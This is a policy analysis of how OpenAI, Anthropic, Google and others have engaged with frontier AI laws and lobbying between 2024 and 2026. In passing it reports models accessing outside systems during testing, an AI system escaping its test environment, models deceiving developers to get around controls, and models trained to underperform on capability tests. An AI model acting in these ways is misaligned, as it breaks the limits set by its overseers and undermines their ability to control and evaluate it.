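OpenAI and Google want laws to cover models based on their capabilities, and Google accepts a compute threshold only as a placeholder. Google considers compute alone a poor guide to risk because a compute threshold covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. Anthropic would start with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the one in the American state laws. It might add a capability threshold later because it expects the training compute needed for a dangerous model to fall.

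Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes the fullest case by a developer against compute thresholds. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, argues that cleaner data and better model designs can raise capability without more training compute. A model can also do better by working through a problem in steps or by using software tools. A threshold on training compute does not count the extra computation, called inference compute, that those techniques use each time the model answers. Cohere adds that risk depends on how people use a model, which training compute does not measure.

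Some of Cohere's evidence is weaker than it looks. Cohere points out that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many. But training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters, so a small model trained on twenty times as much text can use about as much compute as a model twenty times its size. The comparison shows that size is a poor guide to capability, but it is weaker evidence about compute. Cohere's complaint that no existing model was likely to reach the thresholds is also out of date, as CSIS's count of models shows.

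The worry that developers will game the rules is harder to dismiss. A developer near the compute threshold can trim its training run to stay below it, or exploit the rules for counting operations. The Frontier Model Forum would count separately trained models separately, even when they work together in one product, unless the developer also trained them jointly. Under that rule, a company could split a system into several models, each below the threshold. Developers could also game capability tests by training a model to do badly on them or submitting it without the tools that make it most useful.

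Heim and Koessler take the other side, defending compute as an objective first filter that can be applied early. Cohere mostly agrees, calling training compute quantifiable and externally verifiable, and asks for thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for counting it. The Frontier Model Forum accepts compute "for now", as one of several triggers that could lead to a direct evaluation of the model. That is close to Heim and Koessler's position, so the practical dispute is mostly about whether to keep the compute threshold once better tests exist.

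According to Khan, experts have not agreed on how to measure loss of control or a model's contribution to building its successors, and even cyber and biological capabilities lack agreed evaluations. A law triggered only by capability might apply to no one until somebody settled how to test for it.

The proposals also differ in which capabilities they cover. Google's standard would cover cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic also want developers to assess loss of control and AI that automates AI research. A model that greatly sped up AI research but was unremarkable at hacking and biology could fall outside Google's standard.

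### Oversight before a model exists

Moving to capability triggers would probably weaken oversight of training unless some compute rule stayed in place. A developer can estimate a training run's compute before it begins, but nobody can test a model's capabilities until it is at least partly trained. Regulators could test partly trained versions, but they would first have to know that the run was happening. None of the three companies' proposed rules for frontier developers includes anything like the duty to report planned training in President Biden's executive order.

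Models can cause harm before release. The Next Web describes a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta accessed, or tried to access, outside systems during testing. Lehane wants developers to notify the victims when a model under development breaks through another organisation's security and gets into its protected systems. That would help after a break-in, but it would not alert a regulator before a risky run started.

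The proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic cover some of the period before release. Under OpenAI's blueprint, outside assessors would periodically examine highly capable models that a company was using only internally, along with its progress towards AI that improves itself. Anthropic's six-monthly risk reports would include internal models that were substantially riskier than the public ones. These additions are useful because oversight triggered by a model's capabilities could start before a product launch, though only once the developer already has the model.

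OpenAI's September position makes the gap more awkward, because governments that set standards for when development should slow or stop need to know who is training what while they can still intervene. The simplest arrangement would require developers to report training runs above a compute threshold, then use the model's capabilities to decide what further duties apply. Google would instead replace the compute threshold with a capability standard as soon as one was ready. Unless developers also had to report large runs, the government might then learn of a dangerous model only after its developer had finished training it and chosen to disclose it.

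## What developers did when compute rules were written into bills

Companies have to accept or resist particular clauses while legislators can still change a bill. The compute rules that became law in Europe, California and New York were mostly weaker than earlier drafts. Developers had often asked for the weakening, though usually others had too. By 2026, OpenAI was endorsing bills with audit requirements that California and New York had earlier dropped.

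### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, regulated AI according to its use and had no special rules for general-purpose models, but legislators then began adding some. One proposed amendment would have classed a system as high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper recommending that they delete the amendment and rely on the Act's labelling rules, according to TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). OpenAI also argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

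The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave developers of general-purpose models a separate, shorter list of duties. OpenAI got what it wanted on this point, but its paper may not have been decisive, because Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction. TIME obtained the paper through a freedom-of-information request and published it a month after Altman had asked the US Senate for licensing. OpenAI's public statements that spring did not reveal its earlier lobbying in Brussels.

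The EU's AI Act gained its compute threshold after a dispute over whether to regulate models at all. In 2023 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the Act should regulate products, not the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was one of the company's advisers. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for these models with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. The European Parliament refused, and the December deal included binding duties, with the heaviest starting at 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

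Mistral and the French government therefore lost on the main question but did better on the details. The final Act exempts many open models from some of the paperwork, and all of Mistral's released models were almost certainly far below the threshold at the time. It's hard to say how much of this Mistral achieved. France wanted a national AI company to succeed and might have taken the same position without lobbying, and Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha, to think about.

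The Act left much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. By 1 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer had signed.

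Signing the code is weak evidence that a company supports the law, since a company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and find another way to prove it. Mistral signed even though Mensch had joined other European executives that same July in asking the Commission to delay the Act's main obligations by two years. Meta's refusal is more informative, because Meta gave up an easier way to show compliance.

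### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and later versions also required that training cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have created a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and let the attorney general sue over poor safety practices before any harm occurred.

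Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. In an August letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that it would slow innovation and that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. The second argument is consistent with Altman's 2023 call for a federal licence, but a company that wanted no rule at all could also have made it safely, because Congress was not close to passing one.

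Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It asked them to remove the new agency and most enforcement that could take place before any harm. It proposed instead that a developer be liable if its model caused a catastrophe, and that courts consider the quality of the developer's safety plan. In August legislators removed the agency and sharply limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one of "reasonable care". Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain.

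This is the clearest case in which a frontier developer's letter changed a compute bill. Anthropic's requests were specific, the amendments followed within weeks, and Wiener said the amendments addressed the company's core concerns. The final bill was less strict, but it kept the shutdown requirement, yearly outside audits, and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It was still stricter than any state frontier AI law passed since.

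Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, when smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous. Developers make the same objection to compute thresholds. Investors, some AI researchers and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the bill, so the veto can't be credited to OpenAI, Google and Meta alone.

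### From SB 53 to Illinois

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, focused on disclosure. An expert group Newsom convened after the veto recommended in June 2025 that California begin with transparency, and Wiener amended the bill to match. Unlike the vetoed bill, SB 53 did not require a shutdown capability or bar risky releases. An early version would have required outside audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

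Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. In August, OpenAI had instead asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government. The final law includes a similar but narrower clause, which lets a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard. OpenAI welcomed this link with federal rules after the law was signed. The resemblance suggests OpenAI had some influence, but Newsom and many legislators also wanted to avoid duplicating federal requirements.

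New York weakened the RAISE Act after its legislature passed it. The version passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December. The agreed version dropped the ban, was much closer to California's SB 53, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support. Technology companies and their trade groups had pressed Hochul for changes, but she also wanted New York's law to resemble California's. The negotiations were private, so outsiders can't tell with much confidence how much each of these influenced the result.

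Illinois's SB 315, which OpenAI endorsed in 2026, includes the yearly outside audits that California had deleted. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the bill has no system for licensing the auditors. SB 315 also requires developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, as New York does, while California allows 15 days. By endorsing it, OpenAI accepted stricter terms than those in SB 53, which it had only cautiously welcomed, though SB 315 still does not let the state stop a release because a model is dangerous.

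State compute bills can also fail for reasons unrelated to developers' letters. Utah's HB 286, sponsored by a Republican, used the 10^26 threshold and would have required large developers to publish safety plans. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

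### The attempts to displace state law

While states were writing these laws, Congress was considering whether to stop them. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation to a large budget bill. In June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to keep it. Amodei argued against it in the New York Times, calling it too blunt, and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. Negotiators tried shortening the moratorium to five years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

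Supporters then tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. The technology industry welcomed the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to a related federal effort.

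The executive order could not repeal state laws, so its force depended on the courts. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act. Colorado replaced the Act with a milder law in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Act had no compute threshold and mostly concerned AI used in decisions such as hiring. But the case shows that a developer that has written few public letters on frontier bills may be fighting state rules in other ways, such as lawsuits.

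The industry's case for preemption rests largely on the number of state bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. As Broadband Breakfast notes, about $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue if companies adopted AI faster, and the estimate relies on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Only a few of the 1,134 bills concern frontier models, so the total is a poor guide to how much a frontier safety law would save.

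### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In return, developers that had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a federally licensed auditor every six months.

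*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, criticised its preemption clause. So did 203 state lawmakers, who warned that technology companies would use the clause in court against other state laws. That fear was reasonable, since many state laws affect both how a company builds a model and how it offers the model to the public.

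The sponsors divided the draft into eleven bills and reworked the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. The act sorts developers into three tiers, and those in higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
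| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending within 36 months | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending within 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether the safety measures are adequate |

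A developer has to pass both the revenue and the spending test to enter a higher tier. One that had spent $20 billion on research but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however capable its models. One that had spent $20 billion and had $3 billion in revenue would be "large", so it would need the yearly auditor but not the verifier.

The yearly auditor checks whether the company followed its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. The verifier has to judge whether the plan and its safeguards are good enough. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, mitigation is acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard could be loose, because a developer could justify a larger risk by predicting larger benefits. But the bill also gives verifiers a strong reason to be strict. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it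 approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

The bill includes an emergency power to suspend work on a model, which OpenAI left out of its own blueprint. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding, and the developer could challenge it in court. The same section protects developers by making this power the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Companies that had faced improvised government intervention that summer would stand to gain from that limit.

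The July bill no longer requires smaller developers to use a licensed verifier, as the June draft did, but it is stricter elsewhere. It restores to the definition of a serious safety incident cases where a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, which the June draft had left out. Its preemption of state laws is narrower, but Trahan's summary no longer mentions the three-year limit, so the ban on state laws could last indefinitely. Her office says the clause is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois.

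Trahan's office credits the changes to seven weeks of comments but doesn't say which developers sent any. The supporters quoted in her office's *What They're Saying* were mostly safety groups and policy researchers, and none was a frontier developer. Bullock, who had judged the June draft worse than nothing, called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". People like him probably influenced the stricter provisions more than the companies did. It isn't clear who asked for the higher revenue and spending tests for the verifier.

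Events may also have helped. The sponsors introduced the bill the same week that one of them, Erin Houchin, described an advanced AI system breaking out of its developer's testing environment and reaching systems it was not meant to access.

### OpenAI's endorsements and the White House accord

On 9 September, OpenAI backed four California bills while calling for national rules. The bills would create a framework for independent safety assessments, set standards for AI auditors, protect children who use companion chatbots, and require AI models to follow federal screening standards against biological threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. The first two matter most for frontier oversight because SB 53 lost its provision for outside assessment in 2025.

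Within a week, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that a senior OpenAI executive had endorsed third-party safety reviews of the kind in the FRONTIER Act. This did not amount to endorsing the whole bill, in particular its emergency power to suspend development. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates already agreed on disclosure and outside audits.

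On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord with President Trump. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Meta and xAI, which had not accepted the whole EU code a year earlier, signed alongside Anthropic, so signing is weak evidence that a company would accept a binding audit. The accord may also have made a law less likely, because opponents of legislation can cite it as a reason not to pass one.

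By then the FRONTIER Act was moving slowly. In mid-September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Then the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan's November revision would let stricter state laws survive and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

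The full text of the revision was still unpublished at the end of November. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act if it has not passed by then. None of the three speakers on a panel that Keith covered in December expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

### Clearer risks or easier bills

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and endorsed Illinois's audit law in 2026. The company attributes its shift to the jump in what models can do. A more sceptical explanation is that developers began supporting bills once the bills became less demanding and a federal law overriding state rules seemed achievable.

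The sceptical explanation better fits what happened between 2024 and 2025. Anthropic moved from conditional support for SB 1047 to cautious support in about a month, during which the bill changed far more than the evidence about AI risk did. Developers that had opposed or doubted SB 1047 later welcomed or accepted SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, neither of which could stop a model's release. Models became more capable over that period, but the companies had objected to specific duties that the later legislation left out.

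In 2026 OpenAI supported SB 315 and the four California bills, which go further than SB 53, so lighter bills can't explain its support. Anthropic also moved towards a stricter law, from disclosure rules to a power to block releases, and the cyber abilities of its own model gave it a definite reason to do so. This is fairly good evidence that clearer risks changed at least these two companies' positions.

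Hope of federal preemption could explain more of OpenAI's support for state bills than of Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's "reverse federalism", endorsing a state bill is a step towards the federal law that would replace it. But preemption did not look close in September 2026. The Senate had rejected the moratorium almost unanimously, the defence-bill attempt had failed, and Trahan and Obernolte had already narrowed their clause. A company that only wanted to escape state law had little reason to help California write more of it. Anthropic opposed the moratorium and endorsed SB 53 when no federal law was expected, so hope of preemption explains little of its record.

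Pressure is harder to rule out as a motive. When a model breaks out of its test environment, the danger becomes clearer and regulation becomes more likely. In Meckling's model, the greater likelihood of regulation would by itself lead a company to stop opposing a rule and start shaping it. An Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. By September, OpenAI could have expected tougher rules whatever it believed about its models, so the timing of its endorsements is weak evidence for either motive.

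In 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU code and xAI signed one chapter of it. xAI later sued over Colorado's law. Both companies saw much of the same public evidence about risk as Anthropic. If clearer risks were enough to win a developer's support, they should have moved in the same direction, though they may judge the risks to be smaller. The shift in 2026 was mainly by OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is a poor guide to how other developers will behave.

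Developers' responses to Trahan's revised bill could show more clearly than their responses to earlier bills whether they want federal oversight itself or relief from state laws. The revised bill would add duties covering AI that builds AI and let states pass stricter laws, so developers would get more federal oversight and very little relief from the states. In its blueprint, OpenAI already accepts outside assessment of progress towards self-improving AI, so it would mainly lose preemption. Backing the revised bill anyway would be good evidence that it wants oversight for its own sake. If it supported the July version's audits but opposes the revision, preemption was probably a large part of what it wanted.

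## Lobbying disclosures and campaign money

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires a company with its own lobbyists to file a report with Congress every quarter, even if it has said nothing publicly about the bills it lobbies on. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported record spending in the third quarter of 2026. The reports are much less useful for working out what the companies wanted than for tracking how much they spent.

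### What a filing leaves out

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June lists the subjects and bills that its seven lobbyists worked on. It also lists both chambers of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury departments as their contacts. A company must estimate its total lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000 but doesn't have to divide it by bill, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic spent more that quarter on export controls or on health care.

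Companies also don't have to report which side they took, so a listed subject is not enough to identify support or opposition (Exame, *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA*, 2026). According to the lobbying tracker Legis1, for example, Anthropic listed the Senate version of the Chip Security Act, and Nvidia lobbied on the House version. The act would require a way to check the location of exported AI chips. The two companies' entries look much the same, even though Anthropic has publicly argued for tight controls on chip exports and Nvidia for looser ones.

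Companies' federal lobbying totals also leave out most state lobbying, although the main frontier AI laws are state laws. Companies report some of this lobbying to state authorities instead. In a January 2026 California filing, for example, OpenAI named the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition as a political committee it sponsors. Spending by trade associations and allied campaign groups isn't itemized in the federal totals either.

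Outside lobbying firms file their own reports. One firm registered Anthropic as a client with the Clerk of the House of Representatives, and OpenAI paid the firm Miller Strategies in early 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence. A company's own reported total should already include these payments, so adding the two counts some money twice.

### Spending in 2026

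According to third-quarter filings, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million (Infobae, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). The second-quarter figures in the table come mainly from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* (2026), and the usual levels for Google and Microsoft from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

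| Company | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | $5.9 million |
| Google | $3.57 million | Regularly above $3 million a quarter |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | At least $2 million a quarter since 2021 |
| Nvidia | About $1.40 million | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | About $1.20 million | $1.53 million |

Nvidia's figure isn't strictly comparable with the other two. OpenAI and Anthropic use the disclosure act's definition of lobbying, which covers contacts with federal officials and the work supporting those contacts. Nvidia uses the tax code's definition, which also includes state lobbying and campaigns to sway the public but covers contacts with fewer federal officials. Nvidia's total could therefore be higher or lower than it would be under the disclosure act's definition, so its $40,000 lead over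 Anthropic doesn't show that it spent more on the same activities.

The three totals add up to $5.79 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, puts the same companies' combined spending at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, but the choice of method changes only what each reported figure means, so it can't explain why the sums differ. POGO may have added the outside firms' reports, in which case its total is probably too high. Its estimate of growth is more reliable, since the 23% rise it found from the second quarter to the third is close to the rise of about 27% in the companies' own totals.

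Most of the recent growth in lobbying spending comes from newcomers. Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Its spending barely changed over the year, while Anthropic's doubled from $1.01 million. Meta, Google and Microsoft also lobby on privacy, content moderation, online safety and digital taxes, so only an unknown part of their spending concerns AI. Comparing totals therefore exaggerates how much more they spend than Anthropic or OpenAI on rules for frontier AI.

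Frontier developers account for a small part of AI lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Anthropic spent less than $3.53 million on all its federal lobbying that year. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of the federal total, had reported working on AI issues. That count includes lobbyists working on data centres and autonomous vehicles, so many of them probably did not work on rules for training models.

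### Compute, exports and foreign policy in the filings

Several filings name export controls or other international matters.

| Company | Period | Relevant items |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule on exports; an executive order promoting American AI exports; the GAIN AI Act |
| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | The AI Diffusion Rule; the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts; export controls in the annual defence bill |
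| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | Export controls in the AI OVERWATCH Act |
| OpenAI | Third quarter of 2026 | Cybersecurity assessments and safety oversight of frontier models; contact with the State Department |
| Nvidia | Third quarter of 2026 | Export controls |
| Meta, Google and Microsoft | Third quarter of 2025 | Digital taxes and trade |

None of these entries mentions a compute threshold for domestic oversight. The closest is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It would have required licences to export the parameters of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but Anthropic still listed it in its disclosures a year later.

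None of the lobbying disclosures names an international compute agreement. This is only weak evidence that developers aren't lobbying on one, because Anthropic also lists broad headings, such as "Artificial Intelligence Oversight", that could cover such an agreement. OpenAI's contact with the State Department is also hard to interpret, since the two might have discussed a safety agreement, help with foreign sales, or neither.

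Legis1 reports that Anthropic lobbied on the order promoting American AI exports, the item most closely related to support abroad. The filing doesn't show whether Anthropic asked for export support or wanted conditions attached. In the same quarter of 2025, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, so it was involved with both kinds of policy.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that AI lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning industrial policy that helps the companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying list, which includes energy infrastructure, government procurement and federal research money, is consistent with seeking helpful industrial policy. The claim about deterring regulation fits Anthropic less well,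 since it had publicly proposed letting the government block releases.

OpenAI also lobbied for antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Developers might need such protection to warn one another about dangerous behaviour in their models or to agree on when to slow training. It could also protect ordinary collusion if Congress wrote it too broadly.

### Opposing sides in the 2026 elections

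Election spending shows the divisions among companies more clearly than lobbying reports do, because the groups spending the money say which candidates they want to help or defeat. Much of the money goes through super PACs, political committees that can accept unlimited donations and campaign for or against candidates. Super PACs can't give money to a candidate or coordinate their spending with one.

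The largest group is Leading the Future, which had raised over $100 million by November 2025, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale. The group generally opposes AI regulation, especially by states, and an affiliate announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal law that would override state laws.

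Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. In November 2025 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign against him, arguing that state laws like his would slow American progress and help China. Governor Hochul signed a much weaker version of the act the next month, and the campaign may have been one of several pressures on her.

Meta set up its own groups, including the American Technology Excellence Project, which pledged "tens of millions" of dollars to support AI-friendly candidates for state office across the country. Spending on state races makes sense if a company expects Congress to leave frontier rules to the states. Meta's federal lobbying total, though the largest of the six, therefore leaves out an important part of its political activity.

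In February 2026 Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First Action, which supports congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). That is about three and a half times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year. The company also created a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC, which gives to candidates of both parties and is funded by voluntary employee contributions of up to $5,000 a year.

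| Group | Known donors | Sum | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman, Lonsdale and others | Over $100 million raised by November 2025; planned to spend $125 million in 2026 | Lighter regulation, with federal law displacing state rules |
| American Technology Excellence Project | Meta | "Tens of millions" pledged | Elect AI-friendly state candidates |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million from Anthropic | Elect candidates who favour AI safety rules |

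These companies and investors don't lobby as one industry, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. Most of the money, however, appears to be on the side of no regulation. Leading the Future's planned spending is more than six times Anthropic's donation, even before counting Meta's groups. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but Anthropic's donation shows that this is an exaggeration.

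OpenAI's position in this dispute is less clear. Brockman, an OpenAI executive, helped pay for a campaign against the RAISE Act's sponsor, but the company supported the final act and later endorsed Illinois's stricter law. His donation doesn't commit OpenAI, but legislators could reasonably wonder whether it or the company's support for these laws better indicates what OpenAI will do when a bill threatens its business.

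A group's record of wins would also be a poor measure of its influence. Groups can improve that record by backing candidates who were likely to win anyway, and voters may choose a candidate for reasons unrelated to AI. A campaign against a bill's sponsor could mainly affect other legislators, who might drop similar bills to avoid being targeted next and would have little reason to admit why.

### Two studies of influence

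To examine influence more directly, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture by the industry for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals.

Fifteen of the 17 experts said companies exerted influence through agenda-setting, which means shaping the problems and solutions that officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, the category that includes lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, nine mentioned control of information, seven mentioned the prestige of industry figures, and seven mentioned influence over the media. Most of these activities would not appear in a lobbying report. But the study is based on the beliefs of a small group of experts and can't establish how often any of these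 methods changed a policy.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines whether companies were overwhelming regulators with technical information, which would be one route to regulatory capture. The researchers used language models to extract the evidence cited in each of 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests related to AI.

In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did, which may mean that companies leave detailed legal argument to their associations.

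The result is weaker evidence about frontier developers than it might seem, because the business category includes any company that commented, and counting citations misses arguments based on a developer's private knowledge of its own models. A regulator could give more weight to one sentence from OpenAI about how its latest model behaves than to twenty references. The study also did not measure whether agencies acted on what commenters supplied.

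Tran and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed findings on that last point. Some found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. But a study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite a comment just to protect the rule in court.

### Why the totals can't measure influence

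Lobbying spending often rises because a company is in trouble. Nvidia's rose from $640,000 in 2024 to about $6 million in 2025, according to Infobae, during a political fight in Washington over its chip sales to China. A company facing a hostile rule may spend heavily and still lose, while one with friendly officials has less reason to spend. Simply comparing spending with results could therefore make lobbying look useless or even harmful when it had prevented a worse outcome.

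Higher lobbying spending has not always brought AI developers the results they wanted. The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws failed despite lobbying by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Anthropic spent a record amount on lobbying in the first half of 2026, but PYMNTS reports that the government halted the launch of its Fable model in June. Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047, which would have cost very little to write, helped change the bill.

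Access can also be cheap, since a company doesn't need many lobbyists if the president wants to see its chief executive. The Revolving Door Project reports that OpenAI worked with the White House on the June 2026 order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models. OpenAI had reported only $1.02 million in lobbying expenses in the first quarter, so spending alone would be a poor guide to who helped shape the order.

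## What developers ask their home governments to do abroad

In February 2025 the White House invited public comments on its forthcoming AI Action Plan. Mintz (2025) reports that it received 8,755 by the March deadline. In their comments, several frontier developers asked for lighter rules at home and help in foreign markets. The Trump administration did much of what they asked, though it had often announced the same aims first.

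### The March 2025 submissions

OpenAI put relief from state law first in its submission, which Lehane (2025) signed. He counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year. He proposed that developers share information about their models with the federal government and let federal agencies test them, on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, the government would protect participating companies from state rules on the security of frontier models, such as SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed. This plan involved much less oversight than the licensing OpenAI had proposed in 2023 or the compulsory testing it proposed in 2026.

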